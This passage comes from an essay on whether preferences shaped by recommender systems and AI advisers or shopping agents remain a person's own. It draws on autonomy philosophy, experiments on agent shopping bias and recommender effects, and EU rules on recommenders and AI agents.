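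Mele argues that an influence disqualifies a preference if it bypasses the person's reasoning and leaves her unable to shed the result. This test handles preferences implanted by brain surgery well, but Killmister objects that it also disqualifies attitudes formed in an ordinary childhood. Small children can't yet reason about what they absorb, so by Mele's test their parents bypass their reasoning. Many of the resulting attitudes are impossible to shed, including love for one's parents, trust in mathematical proof and respect for evidence. Mele could say that the child endorses these attitudes later, but she would do so by relying on the respect for evidence that her parents instilled. The test would therefore count the foundations of good reasoning as compelled*. It is also too lenient on persuasion, since a skilful persuader can work entirely through a person's reasoning by choosing which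 true things to tell her.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that because values are malleable, the mere fact that something changed them is not an objection. Some changes are legitimate and others are not, and Ammann argues that AI systems are increasingly able to cause both. Ammann judges a change by how far the person directs the process and whether she can slow it, stop it or change its course. Three examples involve jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love it. Elsa comes to love it after joining a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and becomes obsessed within weeks. Ammann counts Daniel's change as legitimate, Elsa's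 as illegitimate and Finley's as somewhere in between, since Finley drifted into it but could have stopped more easily than Elsa.

This seems the most useful answer for judging software, because it comes in degrees and concerns something designers can change. Mele's third condition adds a qualification, since a person may choose a process that she won't be able to stop, as Odysseus did, and the result can still be hers. The test also applies after the preference has formed. *Beyond History* credits Mele with the point that full autonomy depends on how a preference developed and also on the person's control over keeping it and over its influence on what she does. Finley may have drifted into jazz and still own the taste five years later, having had every chance to drop it.

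Ammann also warns against the opposite failure, in which an AI system prevents a legitimate change. Daniel had to sit through several weeks of jazz that bored him, and a feed that relied on his viewing time would probably have stopped offering it after the second evening.

### The student and the law schools

The philosopher Brett Karlan has devised two cases that differ almost only in the source of the influence. His paper *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* uses David Brink's definition of authenticity as acting on the ideals that one reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time. Karlan focuses on explicit beliefs and commitments, and he distinguishes authenticity from autonomy.

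Georgia is a graduate student deciding whether to finish her philosophy dissertation or apply to law school. Like most people researching a question, she wants to gather a broad and representative range of information. She searches on Google, reads the articles that appear, and, partly because of them, starts studying for the law school entrance test. In one version, a group of law schools has secretly paid Google's parent company to give articles that favour law school a higher ranking. In the other, nobody has paid, and the algorithm ranks articles by how useful it predicts Georgia will find them. She reads the same articles in both versions, and they may all be accurate.

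| Test | Paid-for ranking | Ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she endorse her wish? | Yes | Yes |
| Mele: is her wish compelled*? | No | No |
| Christman: would she disown it on learning its history? | Possibly | Probably not |
| Susser and colleagues: did someone manipulate her? | Yes | No |
| Ammann: could she correct its course? | Only partly | Mostly |
| Karlan: does the decision fit her commitments? | No | Not strictly, but he resists the conclusion |

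Frankfurt's and Mele's tests give the same result in both cases, because Georgia endorses the same wish in each and reached it by reading and thinking. Karlan agrees that her autonomy is probably intact either way, since the articles give her genuine reasons. But he thinks something has still gone wrong when the ranking is paid for, and he explains it as a problem of authenticity, because Georgia wanted a representative sample and didn't get one.

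But she didn't get one from the ordinary ranking either. Karlan sees this but is unwilling to conclude that everyday searching is as bad as a secret payment. He considers a rival theory on which authenticity means fulfilling one's deepest life plans. If quiet contemplation suits Georgia best, a routine search can lead her as far from it as a corrupt one, so on this theory the two cases hardly differ. Karlan takes that as a reason to doubt the theory, at least for anyone confident that ordinary searching is harmless.

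The result of Christman's test depends on whether Georgia would feel alienated from her wish to be a lawyer if she learned how it was formed. She would surely be furious to learn about the payment, but she could be angry at the law schools without feeling alienated from the wish. She might read the articles that the ranking buried and still want to be a lawyer. If so, the wish is her own, even though the law schools wronged her.

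One difference between the cases does bear on whether Georgia's wish is her own. The law schools would have paid to promote the same articles no matter how unhappy philosophers tend to be as lawyers. An ordinary ranking would have been somewhat more likely to show her different articles if the facts had been different, though only to the extent that readers find the truth useful. So her wish is less closely connected to the reasons for it when the ranking is for sale. Susser and colleagues' test gives the same result more simply, but an ordinary ranking that was just as one-sided would pass it.

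### Four conditions that make inauthentic choices likely

Karlan uses these cases, and others about hiring and medicine, to identify four conditions under which choices made with an algorithm's help tend to be inauthentic.

- *The decision is complex.* The more there is to consider, the more a person leans on help, and the more any mismatch between her values and the algorithm's output affects the result.
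- *The algorithm helps to a moderate degree.* If she only consults books and friends, no algorithm is involved. If a trading program buys and sells faster than anyone can follow, its supervisor has hardly decided anything, so her decision is neither authentic nor inauthentic.
- *The algorithm is opaque.* It may give a recommendation without reasons, its workings may baffle even its engineers, or the company may keep them secret.
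- *The user knows little about it.* She may not know how such systems tend to go wrong, or may lack the knowledge of society that would help her see why a result is unfair.

Karlan uses the example of Hallie, a hiring manager committed to treating applicants fairly, to show why opacity matters. When she asks her human assistant why the CVs he shortlisted look so similar, he says he wants the "right kind of people", and she refuses to use his list. When she uses screening software instead, she can't question it, and its maker tells her its workings are a business secret. She may end up with the same unfair list and never find out.

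However, these conditions don't explain the difference between Georgia's two searches. Her decision is equally complex in both, and she relies on Google just as much and knows just as little about the ranking. The secret payment makes the ranking somewhat more opaque, but she couldn't have inspected the ordinary ranking either. Karlan's conditions work better as signs of when to check than as a final judgment. He notes that Georgia might have searched more widely if she had known that the ranking was open to hidden manipulation.

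### Noreen's four histories

Noreen's laptop raises the fewest worries. Karlan points out that someone who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla isn't acting on any commitment, so the choice hardly tests whether she is true to herself. Noreen will work out most of what she wants in a laptop while shopping. An agent that favoured a brand because of a secret commission would be manipulating her, but she could return the laptop. The purchase is more worrying if she has a commitment that bears on it, such as buying only things she can repair, because an agent that never asks about that commitment can lead her to break it without knowing.

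Noreen can disown the quarrel clips without knowing their history, because they fail the endorsement test. How her preference formed matters more if, after months of cheerful posts, she has stopped feeling guilty about watching. Christman's test then depends on how she would feel if she learned that the feed had selected those posts because they kept people like her watching. She might still think the posts were right about snobbery. If she would instead feel that someone had worn her down, her new contentment isn't fully hers, even if nobody at the company meant to change her mind. Her taste for documentaries resembles Daniel's for jazz. She suspects they have something to offer, and a feed that drops them whenever she hesitates is blocking a change she would have directed herself.

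The woman using the dating app can look at some men it didn't pick to check whether, like the fox, she stopped wanting what seemed out of reach. If she sees one who sings and her old interest returns at once, she had adjusted to what the app showed her and hadn't changed her mind.

Her wish to teach meets all four of Karlan's conditions. Choosing a career is complex, the chatbot has helped a good deal without deciding for her, she can't see why it made the suggestion, and she knows little about how such systems work. Yet the wish is far from compelled*. She can drop it, and she valued being useful to young people long before the chatbot mentioned schools, so the suggestion built on a value of her own.

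Christman's test is harder to apply, because she would need to know why the chatbot suggested teaching. It may have done so because she had described how much she enjoys fitting children's first glasses, and she would then probably recognise herself in the suggestion. If a teacher-training company had paid for it, she would want to think again. Or the model may have proposed several careers and returned to the one she responded to most warmly, in which case the suggestion might reflect only her politeness. Her old conversations may show who raised the subject and how often, but they won't show a payment, and the model's own explanation may not be accurate.

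## Does it matter who controls the adviser and the options?

Suppose Noreen could inspect everything behind her chatbot's suggestion that she become a teacher, and found that nobody had paid for it. The company could still start selling such suggestions next month, and she might never notice. If her autonomy depends only on what she endorses or how her wish arose, nothing is wrong, because nothing has happened yet. Relational accounts of autonomy do imply a problem, because on these accounts a person's capacity to direct her life depends partly on her standing among other people, including who has power over her.

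Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected feminist work on autonomy in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). Its starting point is that people form their identities within social relationships, and that gender, class and race also shape those identities. Some relational theorists claim only that relationships can help or hinder people in learning to govern themselves. Parents help, for example, when they ask a child what she thinks and take the answer seriously. Others hold that a person's social position is part of what autonomy is. On their view, two people with the same thoughts and past could differ in autonomy because someone else has power over one of them.

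### The deferential wife

The usual test case is the contented wife Thomas Hill introduced in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). She dresses and entertains to suit her husband, moves to another city for his career, and hardly counts her friendships as a reason to stay. Hill thinks she lacks self-respect because she misunderstands her moral rights or values them too little, since she doesn't see that her wishes have the same claim to attention as her husband's. A wife who saw this and still gave way, for instance as part of a fair exchange, would not be servile in his sense.

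Marina Oshana looks instead at the wife's circumstances. In *Personal Autonomy and Society* (1998), she argues that an autonomous person must be able to reflect, have a real range of options, and be secure enough to pursue values that differ from those of people with power over her. A man who willingly becomes a slave, and is happy as one, is not autonomous because his master now decides how he will live. Nor is the wife autonomous if her husband could leave her penniless for refusing him, even if she never wants to refuse.

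Christman, whose own account depends on how a person would react to the history of her desires, objects that, on this view, people who have sincerely chosen obedience don't govern themselves. Others might then feel entitled to discount what they say. Andrea Westlund's *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) proposes a milder condition, that a person must be ready to answer for her commitments when others question them. A nun who can respond to a challenge to her vow of obedience meets this condition even if she argues badly and doesn't win, but a wife who can only refer the question to her husband does not, however happy she is.

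An AI adviser can play the husband's role. Suppose that, a few years on, Noreen's assistant picks her clothes, decides which invitations she accepts and finds her a flat across town. She is pleased with all of it. When a friend asks why she moved, she says the assistant thought the area would suit her, and has nothing to add. She meets Westlund's condition no better than the wife does.

The comparison fails in other ways. The wife serves her husband's wishes, whereas Noreen believes the assistant serves her own, so she need not think her wishes count for less than anyone else's. Her deference is more like a patient's to a doctor. No tradition requires her to obey software, and it won't be angry if she ignores it. She can also leave, although she would lose an adviser that has years of information about her and have to start again with another.

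The company that runs the assistant could also fill the husband's role. Dowding and Taylor (2024), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making, Agency Costs, and Institution-Based Trust*, point out that algorithms don't have interests in the way people do. The company does, and it can change the assistant for millions of customers at once. If it tilts the advice towards its own profits, Noreen is serving someone else's wishes after all, and unlike the wife, she may not know whose they are.

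### Picking a favourite from someone else's list

A company could do this without changing what Noreen wants or telling her anything false. Suppose she would rank five laptops A, B, C, D and E, from best to worst, if she saw them all. Her assistant has a good estimate of this ranking and shows her two or three. If it shows A, B and C, she buys A. If it shows B, C and D, she buys B, and if it shows only D and E, she buys D. If it must show at least two, it can lead her to buy any laptop except E. Each time, she compares the options, picks the one she likes best and endorses the choice.

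On Frankfurt's account, Noreen's preference for D over E is her own, and it would survive any amount of reflection. But she does not control which of her preferences can affect what happens. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes argued that power can work by keeping issues off the agenda, and also by shaping what people want. The first is enough to explain the laptop case. If Noreen sees only laptops like D and E for long enough, that may also shape what she wants, as happened with the singers missing from her dating app.

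She can protect herself by looking elsewhere. If a colleague owns laptop A, the assistant's list loses most of its influence on this purchase. Looking elsewhere works less well for dating profiles, which she can see only inside the app, and for careers, where she may not know what is missing.

Dowding and Taylor note that too many options can leave people worse off, because they can no longer weigh them and end up picking more or less at random. Good software could help a person make a considered choice from a large catalogue. She could also have it favour what she wants on reflection, such as classic films. Somebody has to narrow the list, so it matters whose purposes guide the narrowing, and whether she can find this out and change it.

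### Queloz's objection and Lang's reply

The philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Benjamin Lang have disagreed about this in the case of personalised AI advisers, which Lang thinks could help people become who they aspire to be. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes that such an adviser should reason together with its user. It would show her mismatches between the values she states, the values she is trying to acquire and what she does, and she would take part in resolving them. He presents this as a safeguard against the adviser hijacking her values. It would also help Noreen meet Westlund's condition, since the adviser would regularly ask her to answer for herself.

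Queloz (2025), in *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, replies from the "liberalism of fear", the political theorist Judith Shklar's view that liberal societies should put preventing the worst evils ahead of pursuing the greatest good. He worries that someone more powerful could use the adviser to manipulate its user. He thinks reasoning together doesn't remove this danger, because the two sides are so unequal. If Noreen says she no longer cares about teaching, the adviser can respond, in Queloz's words, "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". The adviser may be wrong, but she will find it hard to resist.

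He also worries that personalisation turns political problems into private ones. If Noreen is exhausted because her shop is short of staff, her adviser may help her sleep better even though she and her colleagues would do more good by complaining together.

In his reply, Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, answers each point.

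He says that an adviser built to his plan would take in information only from its user. Others could then influence the user only through the commitments that any adviser needs to work at all, such as rules of logic, standards of evidence and a theory of how values change. He suggests disclosing some of these. He concedes that checking whether a company has kept to the plan is tricky.

He agrees that the user would find the evidence of the 132 occasions hard to resist, and thinks she should find it hard to resist. If thirty friends and relatives told her the same thing, or if she found the same pattern in her own journal, she ought to take it seriously.

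On politics, he says the adviser would follow the user's own concerns, so a politically minded user would get politically minded help. An adviser that pushed Shklar's outlook on everyone would no longer be personalised.

The first answer is weaker than it looks if one defines domination as the philosopher Philip Pettit does, as the power to interfere with someone at will, whether or not anyone uses it. By this definition, a kindly master who never gives an order still dominates his slave. The adviser in Lang's plan doesn't interfere, but the company that built it could replace it overnight with one trained on other principles. Noreen would therefore depend on the company's good will even if the adviser never misled her. The plan would remove domination only if someone other than the company could stop such a change.

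Lang's comparison with friends is only partly convincing. Thirty friends have separate memories and can contradict one another, and Noreen can read a journal from the beginning, but the adviser alone decides which occasions to count. If she could search the full record and found that most of the 132 remarks came from the fortnight after a good school visit, she might give them less weight. The record is also a poor guide for someone who has just changed her mind, since all her earlier remarks will support her previous view.

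Queloz proposes three constraints on personalised AI: preventing domination should come first, the public should be able to contest the norms built into advisers, and some civic burdens should lie outside personalisation. Lang accepts the first and supports public contestation, with reservations about how much "democratic control" it involves. He resists the third where it would mean artificially steering what a user believes or aspires to. They therefore agree more on how to regulate these advisers than on whether personalisation itself protects anyone.

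### What shopping agents favour

Dowding and Taylor analyze the relation between a user and an algorithm the way economists analyze any delegated task. A customer takes her car to a mechanic because he knows more than she does, and for the same reason she can't tell whether a repair was necessary. If she could check everything he did, she might as well do the job herself. An algorithm can likewise make choices that differ from its user's preferences, because its designers put commercial interests first or because it has an unintended bias.

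Experiments have found plenty of unintended bias. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah and colleagues (2025) had AI agents shop in a mock online store and varied each product's price, rating, position on the page and badges. The table below converts some of their September 2025 estimates of these features' effects into multipliers on the odds that an agent picks a product, with everything else equal. A multiplier of 2 means the odds double.

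| Feature of the product | No special instruction | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and put price first |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the top row of results | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| "Sponsored" tag | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 8.9 | 4.4 | 1.3 |

The agents tended to avoid sponsored products but strongly favored those with an "Overall Pick" badge, which in a real shop the marketplace itself would award. The researchers estimated that, without special instructions, a badged product could cost about three times as much as an otherwise identical one and the agent would be just as likely to choose it. By that estimate, a badged laptop at about $1,830 would be as likely to be chosen as an unbadged one at $600, though this stretches the formula a long way and an agent shouldn't be expected to pay so much extra in practice. When the researchers told the agent to put price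 first, the badge offset a price difference of only about 4%, or $26 on the same laptop.

So a great deal depends on what the principal asks for. Noreen may never think to mention price if she assumes that everyone prefers to pay less. The agent then chooses by whatever weights it learned in training, and the marketplace can affect the result by deciding where to put a badge. She gets a laptop that reflects her preferences on the points she mentioned and somebody else's on the rest. The estimated multiplier for the badge also rose from 6.7 to 8.9 between August and September 2025, so an agent that suited her one month may behave differently the next. Companies have since replaced many of the models, and the sizes of these effects are probably out of date. But the agents that the advertising group Dentsu tested this year, one of which usually considered a single brand, give little reason to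 think the problem has gone away.

Agents also differ in how well they bargain. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate prices on behalf of buyers and sellers. Different models got significantly different deals for the people they represented, and some overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. If richer customers can afford better agents, a seller's strong agent will often face a buyer's weak one. The buyer may still be satisfied, because she never sees the price a better agent would have obtained. Her endorsement of the deal doesn't protect her, since she would object to her bargaining position if she knew enough about it.

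Deliberate commercial influence is harder to measure. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT with some American users. It said it would label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect the answers' content. If it keeps that promise, Noreen can treat an advertisement beside an answer as she would one beside a newspaper article, but she can't do that with a fee that changes which laptops the assistant mentions. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), Britain's digital regulators want businesses to consider how to disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations, and they warn that agents may use personal data to steer people towards worse outcomes.

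In a survey from the regulators' work, reported by Lewis Silkin, 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices, but only 11% would let it order for them. Placing orders themselves protects consumers from mistaken payments but not from steering, which happens mostly while the assistant compares products.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone further than most in regulating recommender systems, although its rules are spread across several acts. One of these, the Digital Services Act, covers social media feeds in the EU. Article 27 requires online platforms to state in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters their recommender systems use, why some matter more than others, and any options users have to change them. Article 38 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender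 system that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests.

These rules give her information and let her turn off profiling, but they don't require the ranking to reflect what she endorses. A platform could comply by explaining that predicted viewing time counts heavily, and still put the clip of the neighbours' quarrel first. If she switched to the version without profiling, she might get posts in order of date or popularity. That would stop the platform from using her weaknesses to hold her attention, but she would also lose the documentaries it had predicted she might like.

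Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

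That sets a high bar. An assistant that secretly took a commission and talked Noreen into overpaying by $50 for a laptop would probably not meet it, because the harm is small. Deceiving her into ruinous debt might. Many of the cases in this section also fall outside the article because an assistant that shows her D and E may use no deceptive technique. The national authorities that enforce the ban would also have to show what she would have decided otherwise, which is difficult if she had no settled preference beforehand.

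The law professor Christoph Busch says in *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) that neither act deals with AI agents that buy things. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would fill that gap. The European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate it, and Jones Day reported on 25 November that there was no timeline (*European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law*, 2026). The draft rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

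The most relevant part is Article 26. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a consumer first using an agent would have to choose whether to confirm every contract it proposes, only some (such as those above a price she sets), or none. She could change her choice at any time. She, rather than the company, would decide whether to be what Feng and colleagues call an approver or an observer.

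Whatever she chose, the agent would have to disclose any payment its provider received for proposing a contract, or any conflict of interest with the seller, and get her confirmation before going ahead. Busch says the aim is to prevent agents from becoming "double agents", according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*. This rule comes closest to what a relational account would require, because the duty arises from the provider's position and applies even if the advice is good. It would also give companies a reason to charge subscriptions, since an agent without conflicts could act without her confirmation, unlike one funded by commissions.

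Lawyers have already found gaps in the draft. According to CIOtrends, the law firm Bristows has asked whether a commission paid after a completed sale counts as payment for "proposing" a contract. William Fry asks whether a shop's own assistant could buy from the shop's catalogue without confirmation, given the shop's interest in the sale. It also notes that the draft's ban on manipulative interfaces protects consumers but does not cover sellers who manipulate the agent, for instance with instructions hidden on a product page. The draft also would not require sellers to admit agents, so a shop could keep its laptops off Noreen's list by blocking her agent.

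A more basic gap is that the confirmation rule covers only the contract the agent proposes. Noreen would learn that the maker of laptop D had paid a fee, and could refuse the purchase, but she might not learn that laptop A existed. If she had seen only D and E, the disclosure would give her a reason to be suspicious of D but no better option.

For feeds, the draft would let users switch off features that encourage compulsive use, such as endless scrolling. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that this leaves too much responsibility with users. She advises European Digital Rights, a campaign group that had pushed for stronger rules. Stray and colleagues found low use of existing controls, which suggests that she is right to worry, since most people are likely to keep the platform's default settings. Members of the European Parliament have made the same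 complaint, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*. The Social Democratic group wants recommendations without personalisation to be the default, and wants platforms to turn on addictive features only for users who explicitly agree to them.

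## Do recommendations change what people want?

Politicians who want feeds without personalisation to be the default presumably think that personalised feeds change the people who use them, and not only what those people see. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of thousands of users, and the results seem to conflict, with some experiments finding a strong influence and others almost none. Much of the conflict arises because "influence" can mean at least four different effects.

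- *Choice.* She watches more videos about cellos.
- *Stated liking.* The app predicts that she will give a video 4.5 stars, and she gives it 4.5 when she would otherwise have given it 3.5.
- *Lasting wants.* Months after deleting the app, she still looks for cello videos.
- *Likeness.* Her viewing comes to resemble everyone else's, or it narrows and resembles theirs less.

A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that the system serving her has at least partly caused. Of these four effects, only a change in lasting wants is clearly a preference shift. Noreen may watch more cello videos because the app showed her that they exist, in which case she already had the preference. She may copy the star rating the app shows without having enjoyed the video any more. A million people who see the same ten videos will watch similar things even if their preferences haven't changed.

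### What people pick

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, cite estimates from 2008 that recommendations drive 35% of product choices on Amazon and 60% of choices on Netflix. These figures count choices made through a recommendation, but some customers would have found the same film or product by themselves, and the figures don't measure how many.

*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) comes closer to answering this question, with an experiment on a film-recommendation site. The researchers grouped films by the site's estimates of how much each user would like them, then randomly chose which films in each group the site would recommend. This let them compare recommended and unrecommended films that the same user was expected to like about equally. Users watched more of the recommended films, and exposure alone could not explain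 the whole increase.

Recommendations change choices partly by giving people information. Someone who has barely heard of a film learns from the recommendation that she would probably like it. This is the most innocent way for software to change a choice. If Noreen picks a laptop because her assistant tells her that the battery lasts 14 hours, she wants what she wanted before and knows more about how to get it.

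Changing the options people see can also redirect their choices, even if nobody learns anything. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants started with an assigned video and then picked each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. Some got a balanced list, with two videos from each side. Others got a slanted list, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that didn't. Three studies used this design, with about 2,500 people in each, and a smaller fourth study showed participants a fixed sequence, for a total of 8,883 people.

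The slanted list raised the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 for conservatives. Someone clicking at random would have shifted by about 12 points because the list contained more videos from one side. So the change in viewing was no bigger than the change in the list alone would produce. Participants picked videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by clicking at random, but they did so with either list.

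Slanted recommendation lists also changed how long some people watched. In one study, moderates who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer when the list was slanted. In another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. These differences are large given that the average session lasted 23 minutes, but participants' opinions on guns and wages hardly changed.

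### Ratings that follow the prediction

In a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested whether a recommender's prediction changes how much people say they like a show. Everyone watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom, and the analysis covered the 206 people who had not seen it before. A control group of 29 rated the episode without seeing a prediction. Before rating it, the others read that a recommender system predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5, both invented numbers. Some saw the prediction before the episode and others after it, and some read that the system was still in early development and its prediction was tentative.

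A second experiment raised or lowered a real recommender's predictions. A third, using jokes, distorted predictions by different amounts for the same person. In all of this work, people's ratings moved towards the predictions they were shown. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, adds that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems and is linear, so a prediction that is two stars too high moves a rating about twice as far as one that is one star too high.

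Psychologists call this anchoring. In one demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune before asking people questions such as how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The answers tended towards the number on the wheel, even though it appeared random. Unlike that question, a film rating has no correct answer, so nobody can prove it wrong.

An earlier experiment that Adomavicius and colleagues describe gives a reason to doubt that the people who saw 4.5 stars actually enjoyed the sitcom more. In that experiment, people re-rated some films they had already seen. When the screen showed no prediction, they largely repeated their old ratings. When it showed a "prediction" one point above or below the old rating, their new ratings moved towards it. They saw the false prediction after watching the film, so it can't have changed how much they enjoyed it at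 the time. It may have changed how they remembered the film, or only the rating they gave.

Even if only the answer changes, the recommender uses the rating as evidence of what the person likes. If Noreen copies a prediction of 4.5, the software will treat her as someone who loves such videos and show her more of them. Its predictions will also look more accurate than they are, because she has been agreeing with them. Adomavicius and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to bias the system in their own favour.

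Displayed predictions also make it harder for platforms to learn what people endorse by asking them. A survey that asks whether Noreen was glad to have watched a clip, next to a label reading "95% match for you", will partly measure the label's influence. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, compared ways of displaying a recommendation and found that graphics distort ratings less than numbers do, but none removed the bias. The re-rating experiment suggests that asking for the rating before showing any prediction would be a simpler precaution.

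### Does listening narrow, and do listeners grow alike?

Holtz and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments on Spotify, with 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast there. For two weeks in spring 2019, they all saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the app's home screen. For one group, a model picked ten podcasts for each person based on their music listening and demographic details. The other group saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of the same age band, sex and country.

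The personalised shelf increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 8 per hundred users to about 10. These figures are low because most people ignored podcasts altogether. The increase came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. Those who would have listened anyway listened slightly less.

To measure variety, the researchers sorted podcasts into 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated each listener's Shannon entropy:

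H = −Σ s × ln(s)

Here s is the share of a person's listening in one category, and the sum runs over all the categories she listened to. Someone who plays only true crime scores 0, and someone who divides her time equally between true crime and comedy scores 0.69. The researchers also measured how far each listener's mix of categories was from the average listener's. Their main results compare the personalised shelf with the popular one, both on the home screen, where the shelf was, and in the rest of the app.

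| | Whole app | Home screen | Rest of the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streams per user | +28.9% | +55.8% | +10.5% |
| Variety within one person's listening | −11.5% | −17.7% | −3.3% |
| Difference between listeners | +6.0% | +14.0% | no clear change |

Personalised recommendations narrowed individuals' listening and made them less like one another. The figures for variety cover only people who played at least one podcast, and the personalised shelf had brought new people into that group, so part of the gap could reflect who was listening. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have listened with either shelf. Entropy, a measure of variety, fell by 0.07 for this group. This is a modest drop, about the same as when someone who splits her listening 70 to 30 between two categories moves to 77 to 23.

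The effect in the rest of the app is more interesting because the experiment changed nothing there. Holtz and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may have affected what people look for by themselves. But the figures would be the same if people found a show on the home screen and later opened the next episode from their libraries. And when the researchers followed the same users until mid-July, the differences between the two groups shrank quickly, in some cases to nothing. In their appendix, they conclude that a short exposure did not change what people seek out, which seems the better reading.

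The experiment tested only very limited exposure to recommendations, though. The ten podcasts stayed the same for the whole two weeks, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a user had played or followed anything. Afterwards Spotify removed the shelf, then gave everybody the personalised version in a less prominent place. The experiment shows that one introduction to a podcast has little effect two months later, but few people were worried that it would have a lasting effect.

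The evidence for longer periods is only observational. In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) studied more than 100 million listeners, who played songs about 70 billion times in July 2019. They measured variety using a kind of map of songs instead of categories. The map was built from 850 million playlists and places songs close together if people often put them in the same playlist, so two Beatles songs are much closer than a funk song and a Gregorian chant. The nearer a listener's songs lie to their average position on the map, the less varied the listening.

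Anderson and colleagues found that music people chose for themselves was typically much more varied than music from stations and ready-made playlists. People whose taste broadened over the months tended to do so by moving away from those stations and playlists. The researchers claim only an association. Algorithms may narrow taste, but what people already want may also affect how they listen. Someone who wants forty minutes of the same mood while cooking will start a station, and someone whose curiosity is growing will search more.

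A recommender's effect also depends on what it replaces. *Follow the guides* (2021) sorted the users of a music service into four types and found that playlists compiled by editors and by algorithms could have opposite effects on variety, depending on the type of listener. It also compared the users' listening with popular French radio stations. The stations repeated songs more than the users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists. A person who switches from recommendations to the radio is still letting someone else choose the music.

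The baseline probably also explains why experiments disagree about whether tastes converge. Holtz and colleagues describe a field experiment on online sales by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar (2019) that found the opposite of the Spotify result. Adding a recommender left individual customers' purchases at least as varied as before, while total sales became more concentrated. They give an example of how both can happen. Four customers each buy a different product (A, B, C or D). A recommender then leads all of them to buy both A and B. Each customer now buys a wider range, but all four buy the same products and nobody buys C or D.

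Holtz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what each study measured, since theirs counted categories and the earlier one counted sales of particular items. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also measured how concentrated streams were among the top 1,000 podcasts and found that personalisation spread them more evenly. A likelier reason is that their comparison group saw a list of popular podcasts. Personal recommendations will make people less alike than a bestseller list does, but may well make them more alike than if each had browsed alone.

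### Seven weeks on X

To test whether recommendations have a lasting effect on what people want, researchers have to remove the recommender and keep measuring. The experiment that has come closest to this on a subject people care about more than podcasts used X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. The main sample was 4,965 people.

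Three quarters of them already used the algorithmic feed because it was the default. So the researchers could study the effects of turning the algorithm on for people who had avoided it and turning it off for people who were used to it. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| After seven weeks | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
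|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Called the investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Unfavourable to President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people in a conservative direction on each of these measures, but switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching it on shifted people by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

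The first row concerns the kind of preference at issue here, because participants ranked policy areas such as inflation, immigration and crime by how much they mattered. The effect came mainly from Republicans and independents, while the views of Democrats hardly changed. The sample was too small to test such differences between groups reliably.

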